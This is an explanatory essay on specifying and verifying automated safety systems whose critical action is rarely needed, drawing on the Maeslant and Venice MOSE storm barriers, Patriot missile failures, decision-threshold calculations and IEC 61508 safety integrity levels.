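# Specifying and verifying an AI system whose critical action is rarely needed

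## Rare decisions with no safe default

Some safety systems wait for years and then have to do one thing correctly. Most cars are scrapped with their airbags unused, although the electronics that control them have checked every jolt for signs of a crash. Storm surge barriers and missile defences also have one critical action that is seldom necessary, and a computer that decides when to take it. Safety engineers have long struggled to specify and implement that decision and to show in advance that it will be correct, because the situations that would test it rarely occur. The problem gets harder when the decision depends on a neural network or a language model.

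A *demand* is an occasion when the critical action is necessary, such as a serious crash for an airbag. An *opportunity* is any occasion when the system decides whether to act, which for an airbag includes potholes and emergency stops as well as crashes. A *wrong hold* is a failure to act when the situation required it, as when a car hits a wall and the airbag doesn't inflate. A *wrong act* is an action taken without need or at a harmful moment, as when the airbag inflates at motorway speed because a wheel struck a pothole.

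Engineers measure the two errors on different scales. For wrong holds they use the *failure probability per demand* (PFD), the chance that the system does not carry out the action correctly when a demand occurs. If the airbag fails in one serious crash out of a thousand, the PFD is 0.001. Wrong acts mostly happen when there is no demand, so engineers usually measure them by the *wrong-act rate*, the expected number of wrong acts per year. If a fleet of a million cars has ten unprovoked inflations a year, the rate is ten for the fleet, or 0.00001 for each car.

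Many machines have a state in which they do little harm, and designers can arrange for most faults to lead to it. For example, a train that loses contact with its signalling system brakes to a standstill. The passengers arrive late, but nobody gets hurt except in unusual places, such as a burning tunnel. Engineers call such a design *fail-safe*. It lets them worry less about many faults, because the train stops safely whether a component has broken or has applied the brakes unnecessarily. A system has no such safe state to fall back on when both acting and not acting can kill people.

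### The Maeslant barrier

The Maeslant barrier stands near Hoek van Holland in the Nieuwe Waterweg, the canal that connects the port of Rotterdam with the North Sea. It has two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it. In ordinary weather the gates rest in docks on either bank and ships pass between them. The barrier closes when the water is forecast to rise above 3.0 metres at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, a town further inland. Both heights are relative to NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is roughly average sea level.

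*Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (1999), by Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, two of whom worked for the company that built the decision software, explains that three requirements shaped the design. The barrier has to keep the sea out of Rotterdam, which lies partly below sea level. The port has to stay open to ships except in unacceptable weather. The Rhine's water also has to get out, since otherwise it floods the city from the inside.

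No gate position meets all of these requirements. Open gates let the sea in during a storm surge. Chaudron and colleagues estimate that closing the gates unnecessarily costs the port millions of guilders, and it also holds back the river. The worst case may be that the barrier closes correctly but then stays shut. Once the river is higher than the sea, the water pushes on the gates from the landward side and can destroy the whole structure. Failing to reopen is therefore also a wrong hold, and the designers set a stricter target for it than for failing to close.

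The barrier's designers gave the decision to close it to a computer because they trusted people less. Their failure analysis assumed that a person makes a mistake about once in every thousand attempts at a complex task such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. That was too often for a barrier that had to be as reliable as a dike.

*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes the control software's three main parts. BOS, the decision computer, orders the barrier to close or reopen and directs the major phases of the operation. BesW carries out most of the movements, running the pumps, valves and dock doors and making the gates float and sink. BesL controls the locomobile, the machine that pushes each gate into the river and pulls it back. The northern and southern banks each have their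 own BesW and BesL.

To close the gates, BesW lets water into the docks until the gates float, then opens the dock doors. BesW then instructs BesL to drive the locomobiles, which push the gates out until they meet in mid-channel. BesW fills the compartments inside the gates with water, which sinks the gates onto a concrete sill on the riverbed. To reopen them, the pumps empty the compartments, the gates rise, and the locomobiles pull them back into the docks.

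This sequence was used during storm Pia on 21 December 2023. *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) gives the times. BOS paged the operating team at about 01:00, and by 03:00 the team was in place on both banks. The request to stop shipping went out at 16:30, and the signals turned red at 18:30. The gates left their docks at 20:10, the time BOS had planned seventeen hours earlier, and were on the riverbed by about 21:30. Around 02:00 the next day, the river behind them rose above the falling sea. The gates were afloat again by 04:00 and back in dock half an hour later, and ships could pass shortly before 05:00. BOS directed the whole closure. The team was there to step in if BOS broke down or seemed about to decide wrongly, but did not have to.

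This was the first automatic closure at the normal closing level since the barrier's completion in 1997. A high tide arrives about every twelve hours and twenty-five minutes, and each is an opportunity for BOS, so there had been about 18,000 by then. The barrier had closed before, but Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, class all the earlier closures as tests or the result of operators' intervention. One of these, in November 2007, took place during a real storm. According to *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a report in the Dutch water-sector magazine H2O, the computer did the work while almost twenty specialists stood by.

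Even a flawless closure of the Maeslantkering stops shipping. During Storm Pia, ships were held up for more than ten hours. The yearly *function test*, a trial closure to reveal hidden faults in the dormant system, can take longer. WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*, a local news item, announced a stop from 12:50 on a Saturday to 04:25 on Sunday.

Harold van Waveren, a senior adviser on flood safety, said the software is now due for replacement in EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), a Dutch television programme's report on overdue maintenance. He called software the largest risk and said staff could always switch it off and close the barrier by hand. This is a good fallback if the computer stops working, but a weaker one if the computer runs normally and wrongly leaves the gates open, because somebody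 has to notice the error first.

### One weapon, both errors

The barrier has handled one storm successfully at the normal level. Examples of failure have to come from other systems, and the Patriot, a US Army air defence system, has failed in both ways. Each battery has a radar, a control station, launchers, and a computer that tracks flying objects, classifies them and, in automatic mode, fires unless an operator stops it.

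On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

After the radar first detected an object, the computer used the object's velocity and the detection time to predict where it would appear next. It then ignored everything outside that patch of sky, called the range gate. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and for each prediction the program converted the count to seconds in 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost roughly a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After an hour, the error was 0.0034 seconds and the range gate was 7 metres off. After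 a hundred hours, about as long as the Dhahran battery had been on, the error was 0.3433 seconds and the gate was 687 metres off, so the radar was looking for the Scud in the wrong place.

The Army already knew about the problem before the attack. It had designed the Patriot to stay at one site for only a few hours. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users reported that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours, and GAO extrapolated that the system would lose its targets after about twenty. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about very long running times but didn't say how long that was, because it assumed nobody would run a battery for so long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Rebooting the computer took at most about 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The system failed because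 it had been left waiting for so long, which is how a rarely used system spends nearly all its time.

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, with a pilot and a navigator aboard. The Patriot's computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence.

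The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British accident summary, lists several contributory causes. The Tornado's identification transponder did not answer the missile battery's coded query, probably because its power supply had failed without any warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider air traffic. The computer's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a descending Tornado fit them. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. The Defense Department story *Probe Says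 Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody had taken a second look. This safeguard did not prevent the next mistaken firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the incident; Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order had the effect of an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no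 missile, since none existed, and locked onto a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, died, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier review of how the Army had fitted the system to its crews, counts eleven engagements by American units, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of the engagements were wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compares the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights. By that count, Patriot shot at about one flight in 20,000. Since many batteries could observe each flight, the true number of opportunities for error ran into the millions, and the error rate per opportunity was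 tiny. But a system with so many opportunities can be right almost every time and still act wrongly far too often. Patriot's two wrong engagements occurred within thirty days, which would be about 24 a year if the campaign had continued at that rate.

### Where the difficulties lie

Real demands are rare, so experience accumulates slowly, and the action can erase the evidence that it was necessary. For the night of Storm Pia, the official forecast at Rotterdam, which assumed open gates, was 3.00 metres, exactly the closing level. Because the gates were shut, the water there reached only 2.44 metres, and nobody can now measure how high it would have risen with them open. The forecast for the seaward side was only 3 centimetres too low, which is decent indirect support for the decision.

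Moving the threshold for action also reduces one error by increasing the other, which shifts risk from some people to others. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Hawley judged that the change effectively removed the Patriot from the fight, and that it was luck that no more missiles came. At the barrier, a lower closing level would catch more dangerous tides but would also stop more ships and hold back more river water. Better information can ease this trade-off. A working transponder on the Tornado would have prevented the shooting without letting any missiles through, and a better storm forecast can reduce both errors at once.

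Some systems also include *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. In the Patriot cases, people had written the rules, and investigators could find the bad ones afterwards. GAO's staff found the machine instructions that caused the error at Dhahran by going through the assembly-language programs, and the British board could identify the missile criteria as too broad. Training stores a neural network's behaviour in a large set of numbers, with no written rule for which aircraft count as missiles or which tides count as dangerous. Training also needs examples. A network that learned when to close the Maeslant barrier from the barrier's own history up to the end of 2023 would have had about 18,000 high tides to learn from, but only one closure at the normal level.

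## Define the demand, the action and both errors

Before engineers can program a rare decision or train a network to make it, they must write down the right decision for each situation. They first describe the demand as an event in the world, then choose the measurement or forecast that will serve as a proxy for it. Next, they list every action the system can take in each phase and define what would count as wrongly taking or wrongly withholding each one. They also list their assumptions about sensors, forecasts and surroundings. They set the threshold for acting last because it depends on all the rest.

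Defining a demand by the threshold in the program can hide failures caused by bad forecasts. An engineer might define a demand at the Maeslant barrier as "a forecast above 3.00 metres at Rotterdam". By that definition, a bad forecast could never cause a wrong hold. If a storm that nobody had predicted flooded the city, there would have been no demand, so the flood would not count as a failure of the barrier.

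### The event and its stand-in

Rotterdam has at least two candidates for the event. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, works with the critical water level, the level at which engineers expect the dikes behind the barrier to fail, and puts it at 3.6 metres above mean sea level. The other candidate is the closing level of 3.0 metres. Mooyaart's distribution of extreme sea levels allows a comparison. The expected number of times per year that the sea rises above a level of h metres is

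10^(−(h − 2.1) / 0.75).

By this formula, the sea passes 3.0 metres about once in 16 years and 3.6 metres once in a hundred. Setting the threshold for a demand at 3.0 metres instead of 3.6 therefore gives about six times as many demands. The threshold also determines whether some closures are errors, since closing the gates for a tide that would have reached 3.3 metres is correct if a demand begins at 3.0 metres but wrong if it begins at 3.6.

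The dikes' breaking point is probably too high a threshold for needing the barrier closed. The official forecast for storm Pia was 60 centimetres below it, yet Zijderveld and colleagues credit the closure with preventing major disruption in the area behind the barrier, where the rivers were also high. The definition has to include harm that begins well before the dikes fail, for instance as a penalty that rises with the water level.

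The stand-in has to be a forecast because a high tide can't be measured in advance. According to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), an official Dutch review of a plan to replace some of the barriers' control systems, BOS predicts the water level from data such as wind speed and direction. Moving the gates into position takes two and a half hours on average, and the port needs notice before that. The closing level is below the critical level to allow for forecast errors, the slope of the river between the barrier and the cities, and wind that piles up water behind the gates.

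Mooyaart's worked example has a closing level of 3.1 metres and a normally distributed forecast error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the sea is going to peak at h metres, the probability of a decision to close is Φ((h − 3.1) / 0.2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 16 percent for a peak of 2.9 metres, 50 percent for 3.1 metres and 99.4 percent for 3.6 metres, the critical level. Most wrong decisions happen close to the closing level, where they do the least damage. A storm that just reaches the critical level would go without a closing decision about six times in a thousand.

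### Every phase has its own two errors

Closing the barrier requires BOS to make a series of decisions over most of a day, and at each one it can either act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should.

| Phase | Wrong hold | Wrong act |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Nobody calls the team or warns the port, so ships are still in the channel when the gates have to move | Ships stop for a tide that needs no closure |
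| Close | The gates stay open, or close so late that the sea has already filled the river behind them | The gates close for a harmless tide, or so early that river water builds up behind them |
| Hold closed | The control system fails to adjust the water inside the gates as conditions change | The gates float up while the sea is still high |
| Reopen | The gates stay down after the river has risen above the sea | The gates open although the next dangerous tide leaves no time to close them again |
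| Close again | The gates stay in dock for a second surge in the same storm | The gates close for a second tide that was harmless, and trap river water |

The table's rows interact. A late closure may count as a success in a log of gate movements, even though the basin behind the gates is then relatively full and a flood is more likely. Mooyaart treats these closures as partial failures. The table also separates preparing from acting, which matters for a system like the Patriot, where an order to get launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire.

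Deciding when to reopen a barrier can be harder than deciding when to close it. The Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south on the Dutch coast, also closed during storm Pia. It can open only when the sea outside is lower than the water inside, and the storm kept the following low tide unusually high. Zijderveld and colleagues report that for quite some time it was uncertain whether the barrier could open at low water or would have to stay shut through the next high tide. The sea eventually dropped just far enough. A specification that covered only closing the gates would have left the operators without a rule for those hours.

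In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi moved off after a collision while a pedestrian was beneath it. Clearing the road is often sensible after a minor collision, but here it was wrong. The specification for an emergency stop therefore needs separate conditions for staying stopped and for driving on, and the conditions for driving on must include that nobody is under the car.

### Write down the assumptions

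Each cell of the table depends on conditions outside the computer. On the day of storm Pia, the port received a first warning at 12:10 and later had two hours to clear the channel near the barrier. BOS's plan was sound only if two hours were enough, the water gauges worked, and the forecast was about as accurate as usual. If one of these conditions fails, a program can follow its specification exactly and still produce the wrong result. At Dhahran, the failed assumption was that a Patriot battery would never run for long.

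Assumptions that exist only in engineers' heads or in old program code get lost. Rijkswaterstaat wanted to replace the software of BesL, which drives the Maeslant barrier's locomobiles, and of the equivalent system at the nearby Hartel barrier. It lacked adequate documentation, so it had people reconstruct what the existing programs do. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing found that this reconstruction still had 77 open questions for BesL and 15 for the Hartel barrier, which nobody could answer without the code. The automated test environment had a different basis from the reconstruction. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing concluded that the software, the reconstruction and the tests were three different realities. A new program could therefore behave differently from the old one without the tests revealing it.

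The two barriers had about 2,100 incidents in twelve years, and the reviewers could trace none of them to an error in the old software. A system can evidently work well for decades without a good specification, at least while the same software keeps running. The lack of one becomes dangerous once somebody has to change the software, and the reviewers advised keeping the existing programs unless they proved too unreliable.

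### The threshold rule

With the errors defined, the threshold for acting follows from their costs. Let p be the probability that the coming opportunity is a demand, C_hold the cost of a wrong hold and C_act the cost of a wrong act. Holding does harm only if there is a demand, so its expected cost is p × C_hold. Acting does harm only if there is none, which gives an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_act. Acting is the better choice when

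p × C_hold > (1 − p) × C_act,

which rearranges to

p > C_act / (C_act + C_hold).

Both costs are measured relative to the correct decision. A necessary closure also stops the ships, so C_hold is the flood damage minus the cost of the closure that would have prevented it.

Suppose a wrong act causes a loss of 10 units and a wrong hold causes a loss of 1,000. The probability threshold for acting is then 10/1,010, or just under 1 percent. A system that follows this rule will often seem mistaken. Of a hundred closures ordered at a probability of 1 percent, about 99 will be unnecessary. Those 99 closures cause a total loss of 990 units, while holding all hundred times would cause an expected loss of 1,000 from one flood.

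The rule requires a number for each harm, in the same unit. Engineers can't supply these numbers alone, because somebody has to weigh delayed ships against flooded homes. The harms also vary by occasion. Closing a barrier while the river is high does more harm than closing it in a dry month, so the same forecast can justify closing it on one day and leaving it open on another.

The rule also relies on p being accurate. A forecast is *calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 1 percent happen about 1 percent of the time. If a forecast understates every probability fivefold, it reaches 1 percent only when the true probability is 5 percent, so the system wrongly holds at every true probability between 1 and 5 percent. Just below 5 percent, the average loss is 50 from holding and 9.5 from acting, so each decision to hold adds about 40 in avoidable loss. If a forecast overstates every probability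 fivefold, the system acts once the true probability reaches 0.2 percent. At that point, the average loss is about 10 from acting and 2 from holding, so the avoidable loss is only about 8.

With these costs, a forecast that understates the probability of a demand can do five times as much damage per decision as one that overstates it by the same amount. Designers who aren't sure of the calibration therefore have reason to set the threshold lower. They will rarely be sure, because even if ten tides a year received a forecast of 1 percent, a century of records would contain only about ten demands to check that forecast against.

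### How BOS decides to close

BOS closes the barrier if it predicts a level above 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or above 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, without comparing probabilities. Even a rule this short can be misstated. Waasdorp's (2025) master's thesis on the barrier's reliability, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, joins the two levels with "and". A program written that way would have left the gates open during storm Pia, when the official forecast was 3.00 metres at Rotterdam but only 2.40 metres at Dordrecht.

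The storm report by Zijderveld and colleagues is also inconsistent. Its table of closing levels lists "above 3.00 metres" for Rotterdam, but a note in an annex equates the closing criterion with the alarm level, which the annex gives as 2.60 metres. Readers who know the barrier will see that 3.00 metres is meant, but a programmer working from the annex would make the barrier close far more often.

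The official forecast of 3.00 metres equalled the closing level, so strictly it was not "above" it. The closure did not depend on this, because BOS makes its own predictions and had called up the team about nine hours before the forecasting service issued that figure. But the official forecast and the BOS forecast are separate proxies for the same event. On a night this close to the threshold, a difference of a few centimetres between them could mean that BOS closes the barrier when the official forecast is not above the closing level, or leaves it open when the official forecast is. The supervising team therefore has to know beforehand which forecast counts.

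Waasdorp describes two procedures for closing the barrier. The choice depends on the discharge of the Rhine at Lobith, where the river enters the Netherlands. Below 6,000 cubic metres per second, the barrier can close once the sea has risen to 2 metres above NAP. Above 6,000, BOS times the closure for slack water, the short pause when the tidal current reverses, because closing then leaves more room behind the gates for the river water that collects there. At high discharge, an order to close at the 2-metre mark would therefore be wrong even if the barrier did need to close.

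A complete specification must also cover this rule's edge cases. Waasdorp's description gives procedures for discharges above and below 6,000 cubic metres per second, but not for exactly 6,000. The designers must also decide what happens if the discharge crosses that threshold after BOS has planned a closure, or if the measurement from Lobith doesn't arrive. These cases are unlikely on any given night, but the system may run for decades, and its response must be programmed before the storm.

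A fixed closing level can match the threshold rule only while the forecast error stays the same size. This example uses Mooyaart's critical level of 3.6 metres, the costs of 10 and 1,000, and an assumed standard deviation of 0.2 metres for actual levels around the forecast. The probability of a demand then reaches 1 percent at a forecast of 3.13 metres, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the critical level. That is close to the 3.00 metres that BOS uses, though partly by luck, since the costs are invented and the real level also allows for the river's slope and the wind. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.4 metres, the barrier should close at a forecast of 2.67 metres. If the computer still closed it at 3.00 metres, the risk could reach up to 6.7 percent before closure, nearly seven times the 1 percent that the costs justify.

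Forecast errors do vary this much. For storm Pia, the official forecasts for the main Dutch stations ranged from 3 centimetres too low to 58 centimetres too high, and the forecasting service's own standard allows a deviation of 65 centimetres. Forecasters can estimate the uncertainty by running a weather model many times with slightly different starting conditions. They did this with 50 runs in the days before Pia, and the level that Hoek van Holland reached was in the upper part of the range from 17 December. A specification could use that spread directly by setting the threshold as a probability, but the rule would be more complicated and harder for the supervising team to check in the middle of the night.

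### Acting removes the evidence of need

When a system does not act, people can soon tell whether that was right by whether the street floods. After it acts, they cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. On the night of storm Pia, the water at Rotterdam stayed well below the forecast because the gates were shut. By agreement with the barrier's managers, the forecasting service always assumes an open barrier, so every successful closure makes the forecast look far too high. Zijderveld and colleagues note that the service is to discuss this convention with the managers and others to avoid public misunderstanding.

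The Rotterdam record could also mislead a computer program. If an engineer used it to correct the forecasts or train a network, the night of storm Pia would enter the data as a forecast 56 centimetres too high and a water level well below the closing level. A program fitted to such records would tend to treat closures as unnecessary. The specification should therefore state how to score a decision after an action, and which instruments to use.

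At the barrier, the seaward gauge at Hoek van Holland recorded 3.13 metres during Pia against a forecast of 3.10, but this checks only part of the prediction. The level at Rotterdam with open gates would also have depended on the river and on how the surge travelled up the channel, and no gauge could record that level because the gates were closed. Engineers can estimate it by running a hydrodynamic model with the gates open and the measured sea level and wind, but the estimate may share its errors with the forecast it is supposed to check.

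Venice uses the same kind of check for MOSE, its barrier of 78 hinged gates on the seabed at the lagoon's inlets. On 2 December 2020, while the gates were up, stations on the seaward side recorded 124 to 132 centimetres, according to *Aggiornamento eventi mareali legati alle perturbazioni meteorologiche del periodo 2 dicembre* (2020), a bulletin from the city's tide forecasting centre, Centro Previsione e Segnalazione Maree. The sea stayed for about four hours above 110 centimetres, the level MOSE is meant to keep out of the city, so the closure was justified.

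Even a seaward gauge isn't entirely independent of the action. In *The first operations of Mo.S.E. system to prevent the flooding of Venice*, Mel, Viero and colleagues (2021) found that during the first closures, water levels outside the gates were irregular just after the gates had risen. The disturbance was minor, but one that small may determine whether a closure counts as necessary when the forecast is within a few centimetres of the threshold.

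### Venice leaves its gates down

Six days after that closure, on 8 December 2020, MOSE stayed down and Venice flooded. CNN reported a peak of 138 centimetres; Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* gives 144. The water covered St Mark's Square and entered the basilica. People decide when to raise MOSE, but the weaknesses were in the rule they had to apply and would have been just as harmful in a program.

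MOSE is meant to keep the water in Venice below 110 centimetres, but while it was still being tested, the plan was to raise it only when the forecast exceeded 130. According to CNN, about 12 percent of the city is under water at 110 centimetres and almost half at 130. The plan therefore allowed some of the floods that the barrier was built to prevent. ANSA's *Mose definite regole emergenza con 130 cm si alzano le barriere*, an Italian news agency report from just before the first real closure, describes the emergency procedure. From 130 centimetres upwards the barriers "could" go up, so raising them was permitted but not required. Two officials would decide, and their decision became final six hours before the event.

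The day before the flood, a panel of forecasters from three institutes predicted a peak of 120 to 130 centimetres at 15:10 the next day. Their bulletin, Centro Previsione e Segnalazione Maree's *Aggiornamento eventi mareali legati alle perturbazioni meteorologiche del periodo 8 dicembre* (2020), warned that small weather systems of this kind are hard to predict even at short range, and that levels above 130 centimetres could not be ruled out. The panel planned to meet again at noon on the 8th. The decision would have become final six hours before the expected peak, at about 09:10, almost three hours before that meeting. The authorities realised that the forecast was too low only when it was too late to raise the gates, as ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020) reported. They raised the gates the day after the flood.

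CBS News' *Venice flooded as new $8 billion dam system fails to activate* quotes Venice's mayor, Luigi Brugnaro, as explaining that "to activate MOSE a bigger forecast is necessary". He described the activation rule correctly, but the rule was flawed because it used only a single number when the forecasters had supplied a range and a warning. If the actual level scatters around 125 centimetres, the middle of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the probability that it exceeds 130 centimetres is 31 percent. By the threshold rule, raising the gates was then the right choice if a missed flood costs more than about 2.2 times as much as an unnecessary closure. If a demand begins at 110 centimetres, one was almost certain.

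The officials had not kept strictly to the trigger before, either. On 16 October they raised MOSE although the models had predicted 115 to 125 centimetres, with 130 possible, according to *Analisi ex post dell'evento mareale a Venezia del 16 ottobre 2020* (2020) by ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute. Mel and colleagues put the forecast at 125 to 130. On either figure, the case for acting was hardly stronger than on 8 December. The sea peaked at about 117 centimetres, so the closure was wrong by the testing trigger but right by the barrier's purpose. MOSE had no specific management protocol during the tests, as Mel (2021) notes in *Exploring the partial use of the Mo.S.E. system as effective adaptation*, and the officials' discretion kept Venice dry in October but did not protect it in December.

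A better forecast would have prevented the December flood, and Eos treats forecasting as the main remedy. But forecasts for a shallow, wind-driven sea will keep missing by several centimetres, so the rule for raising the gates should work despite those errors. ANSA reported that the body coordinating MOSE later decided to raise the gates at a forecast of 120 centimetres from the next autumn and at 110 within two years. That matches the trigger to the barrier's purpose, but more closures will cost the port and the fishing industry more and reduce the flow of seawater that keeps the lagoon clean. The trade-off will worsen as the sea rises. Mel cites estimates that another 30 centimetres would mean almost a hundred closures a year.

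## Set a failure target for each error

No system can avoid both errors entirely, so engineers need a limit on how often each may occur. For wrong holds, they usually start from the yearly harm that society will tolerate and work backwards to a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Wrong acts need a separate calculation because their number depends on how many opportunities the system has to act wrongly, and a rarely used system has far more of these than demands.

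### From tolerable harm to a PFD

The expected yearly harm from wrong holds is

harm rate = demand rate × PFD × chance of harm given a failure.

Suppose a barrier faces 0.1 demands a year, or one in ten years. If it fails to close, there is a 10 percent chance of a flood. Society tolerates 10⁻⁴ floods a year, or one in 10,000 years. The highest acceptable PFD is then

10⁻⁴ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻²,

so the barrier may fail at one demand in a hundred.

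These round numbers are close to those for the Maeslant barrier. In Mooyaart's distribution, the sea passes 3.0 metres about 0.063 times a year and the dikes' critical level of 3.6 metres 0.01 times a year. If a demand begins at 3.0 metres, about 16 percent of demands would cause a flood if the gates stayed open. If it begins at 3.6 metres, every demand would cause one. A PFD of 10⁻² gives 10⁻⁴ floods a year under either definition, but mixing the two gives the wrong target. Combining the demand rate for 3.0 metres with a 100 percent chance of a flood makes the target six times too strict, and combining the rate for 3.6 metres with a 16 percent chance makes it six times too lax.

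The formula also assumes that the system is equally likely to fail at every demand. Suppose the barrier fails in 5 percent of the storms that could break the dikes and in 0.5 percent of the milder ones. If one storm in ten could break the dikes, the average PFD is 0.95 percent, which meets the target. But the flood rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, five times what society tolerates. Mooyaart treats failures to close as independent of the water level because most of them come from hidden faults, equipment under repair, software or staff. That may not hold everywhere. Mooyaart notes that some high waters at the Thames barrier in London come from spring tides in calm weather and others from storms, and that failures are more likely during the storms.

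The tolerable harm has to cover every cause of flooding, so a failure to close can't use up all of it. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), an official evaluation of the Dutch standards for barriers and dams, explains how the government divided the allowance when it set limits for their collapse. A barrier's failure may add at most 10 percent to the flood risk that the law permits for the dikes behind it, which gives

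barrier failures per year ≤ permitted floods per year / (10 × chance of a flood given a barrier failure).

If the barrier in the worked example were allowed to account for only 10 percent of the tolerable floods, its PFD would have to fall from 10⁻² to 10⁻³.

Mooyaart estimated what each cause contributes at the Maeslant barrier by simulating 100 million random combinations of surge, tide, river discharge and other conditions. With a PFD of 1/100, the water behind the barrier passed the critical level 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ times a year. Failed closures caused more than 70 percent of these cases, river water collecting behind closed gates about 14 percent, and forecast errors about 7 percent. Lowering the PFD to 1/1,000 cut the total only to about a third, 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, because the other causes remained. Beyond that point, a stricter target for closing would achieve little without better forecasts or more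 room for river water.

### The levels of IEC 61508

Engineers in many industries express these targets in the levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, has separate targets for low and high demand. Demand is low if the safety action is needed no more than once a year. A hidden fault can then persist for months before a test or a demand reveals it, so the standard limits the chance that the system is faulty when a demand comes. When demands are more frequent, almost every dangerous fault soon does harm, so the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

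For low demand, each *safety integrity level* (SIL) covers a factor of ten:

| Level | PFD | Failures to act |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers can estimate the PFD of a pump from how often such pumps break and how often someone tests them. Software fails when a situation triggers a design error, not because it wears out, and engineers can't count the errors they haven't found. For software, the standard therefore ties each level to a set of development methods.

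The builders of BOS used a draft of the standard, then numbered IEC 1508, and classed BOS as SIL 4. At that level, according to Chaudron and colleagues, the draft "highly recommended" inspections and reviews, an independent test team, and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. A team that omits a highly recommended method must justify the omission to the safety assessor. Chaudron and colleagues add that none of these methods can fully assure correctness. A SIL 4 rating therefore means that people built the software with great care, but not necessarily that they measured a PFD below 10⁻⁴. Measuring that would take tens of thousands of trials.

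The current edition, the second, dates from 2010 and still highly recommends formal methods at SIL 4. Its software part also covers later modifications and support tools such as compilers, according to IEC (2010). A separate specification, IEC (2024), gives requirements and guidance for using formal methods. Voting on the software part of the third edition ended on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists among the changes clearer requirements on formal methods and a clearer distinction between the level a system needs and the level its development methods can support. On its *Standards Development* page, the 61508 Association, an industry group, says it expects publication in early 2027. The first part of the new edition will clarify how artificial intelligence falls within the standard's scope, but IEC limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside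 guidance.

The four levels limit only failures to carry out the safety function. The standard calls it a *safe failure* when the system acts unnecessarily and this puts the equipment into a safe state. The term suits a train that brakes for no reason, but it is misleading for a barrier. A computer that closed the gates at every high tide would easily meet a SIL 4 target for closing, so unnecessary actions need a separate limit.

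### Needless actions and the base rate

About 705 high tides reach the Maeslant barrier each year. If its computer had a 0.1 percent chance of ordering a needless closure at each one, it would do so about seven times in ten years, despite being right 99.9 percent of the time. With one demand in ten years, there would be about seven needless closures for each needed one.

The ratio is so poor because the *base rate*, the share of opportunities that are demands, is only about one in 7,000 here. To get down to one needless closure for each needed one, the false-alarm chance per tide would also have to be about one in 7,000, seventy times smaller than the PFD of 1/100 from the worked example. Rare demands therefore make the target for wrong holds easier to meet and the target for wrong acts harder.

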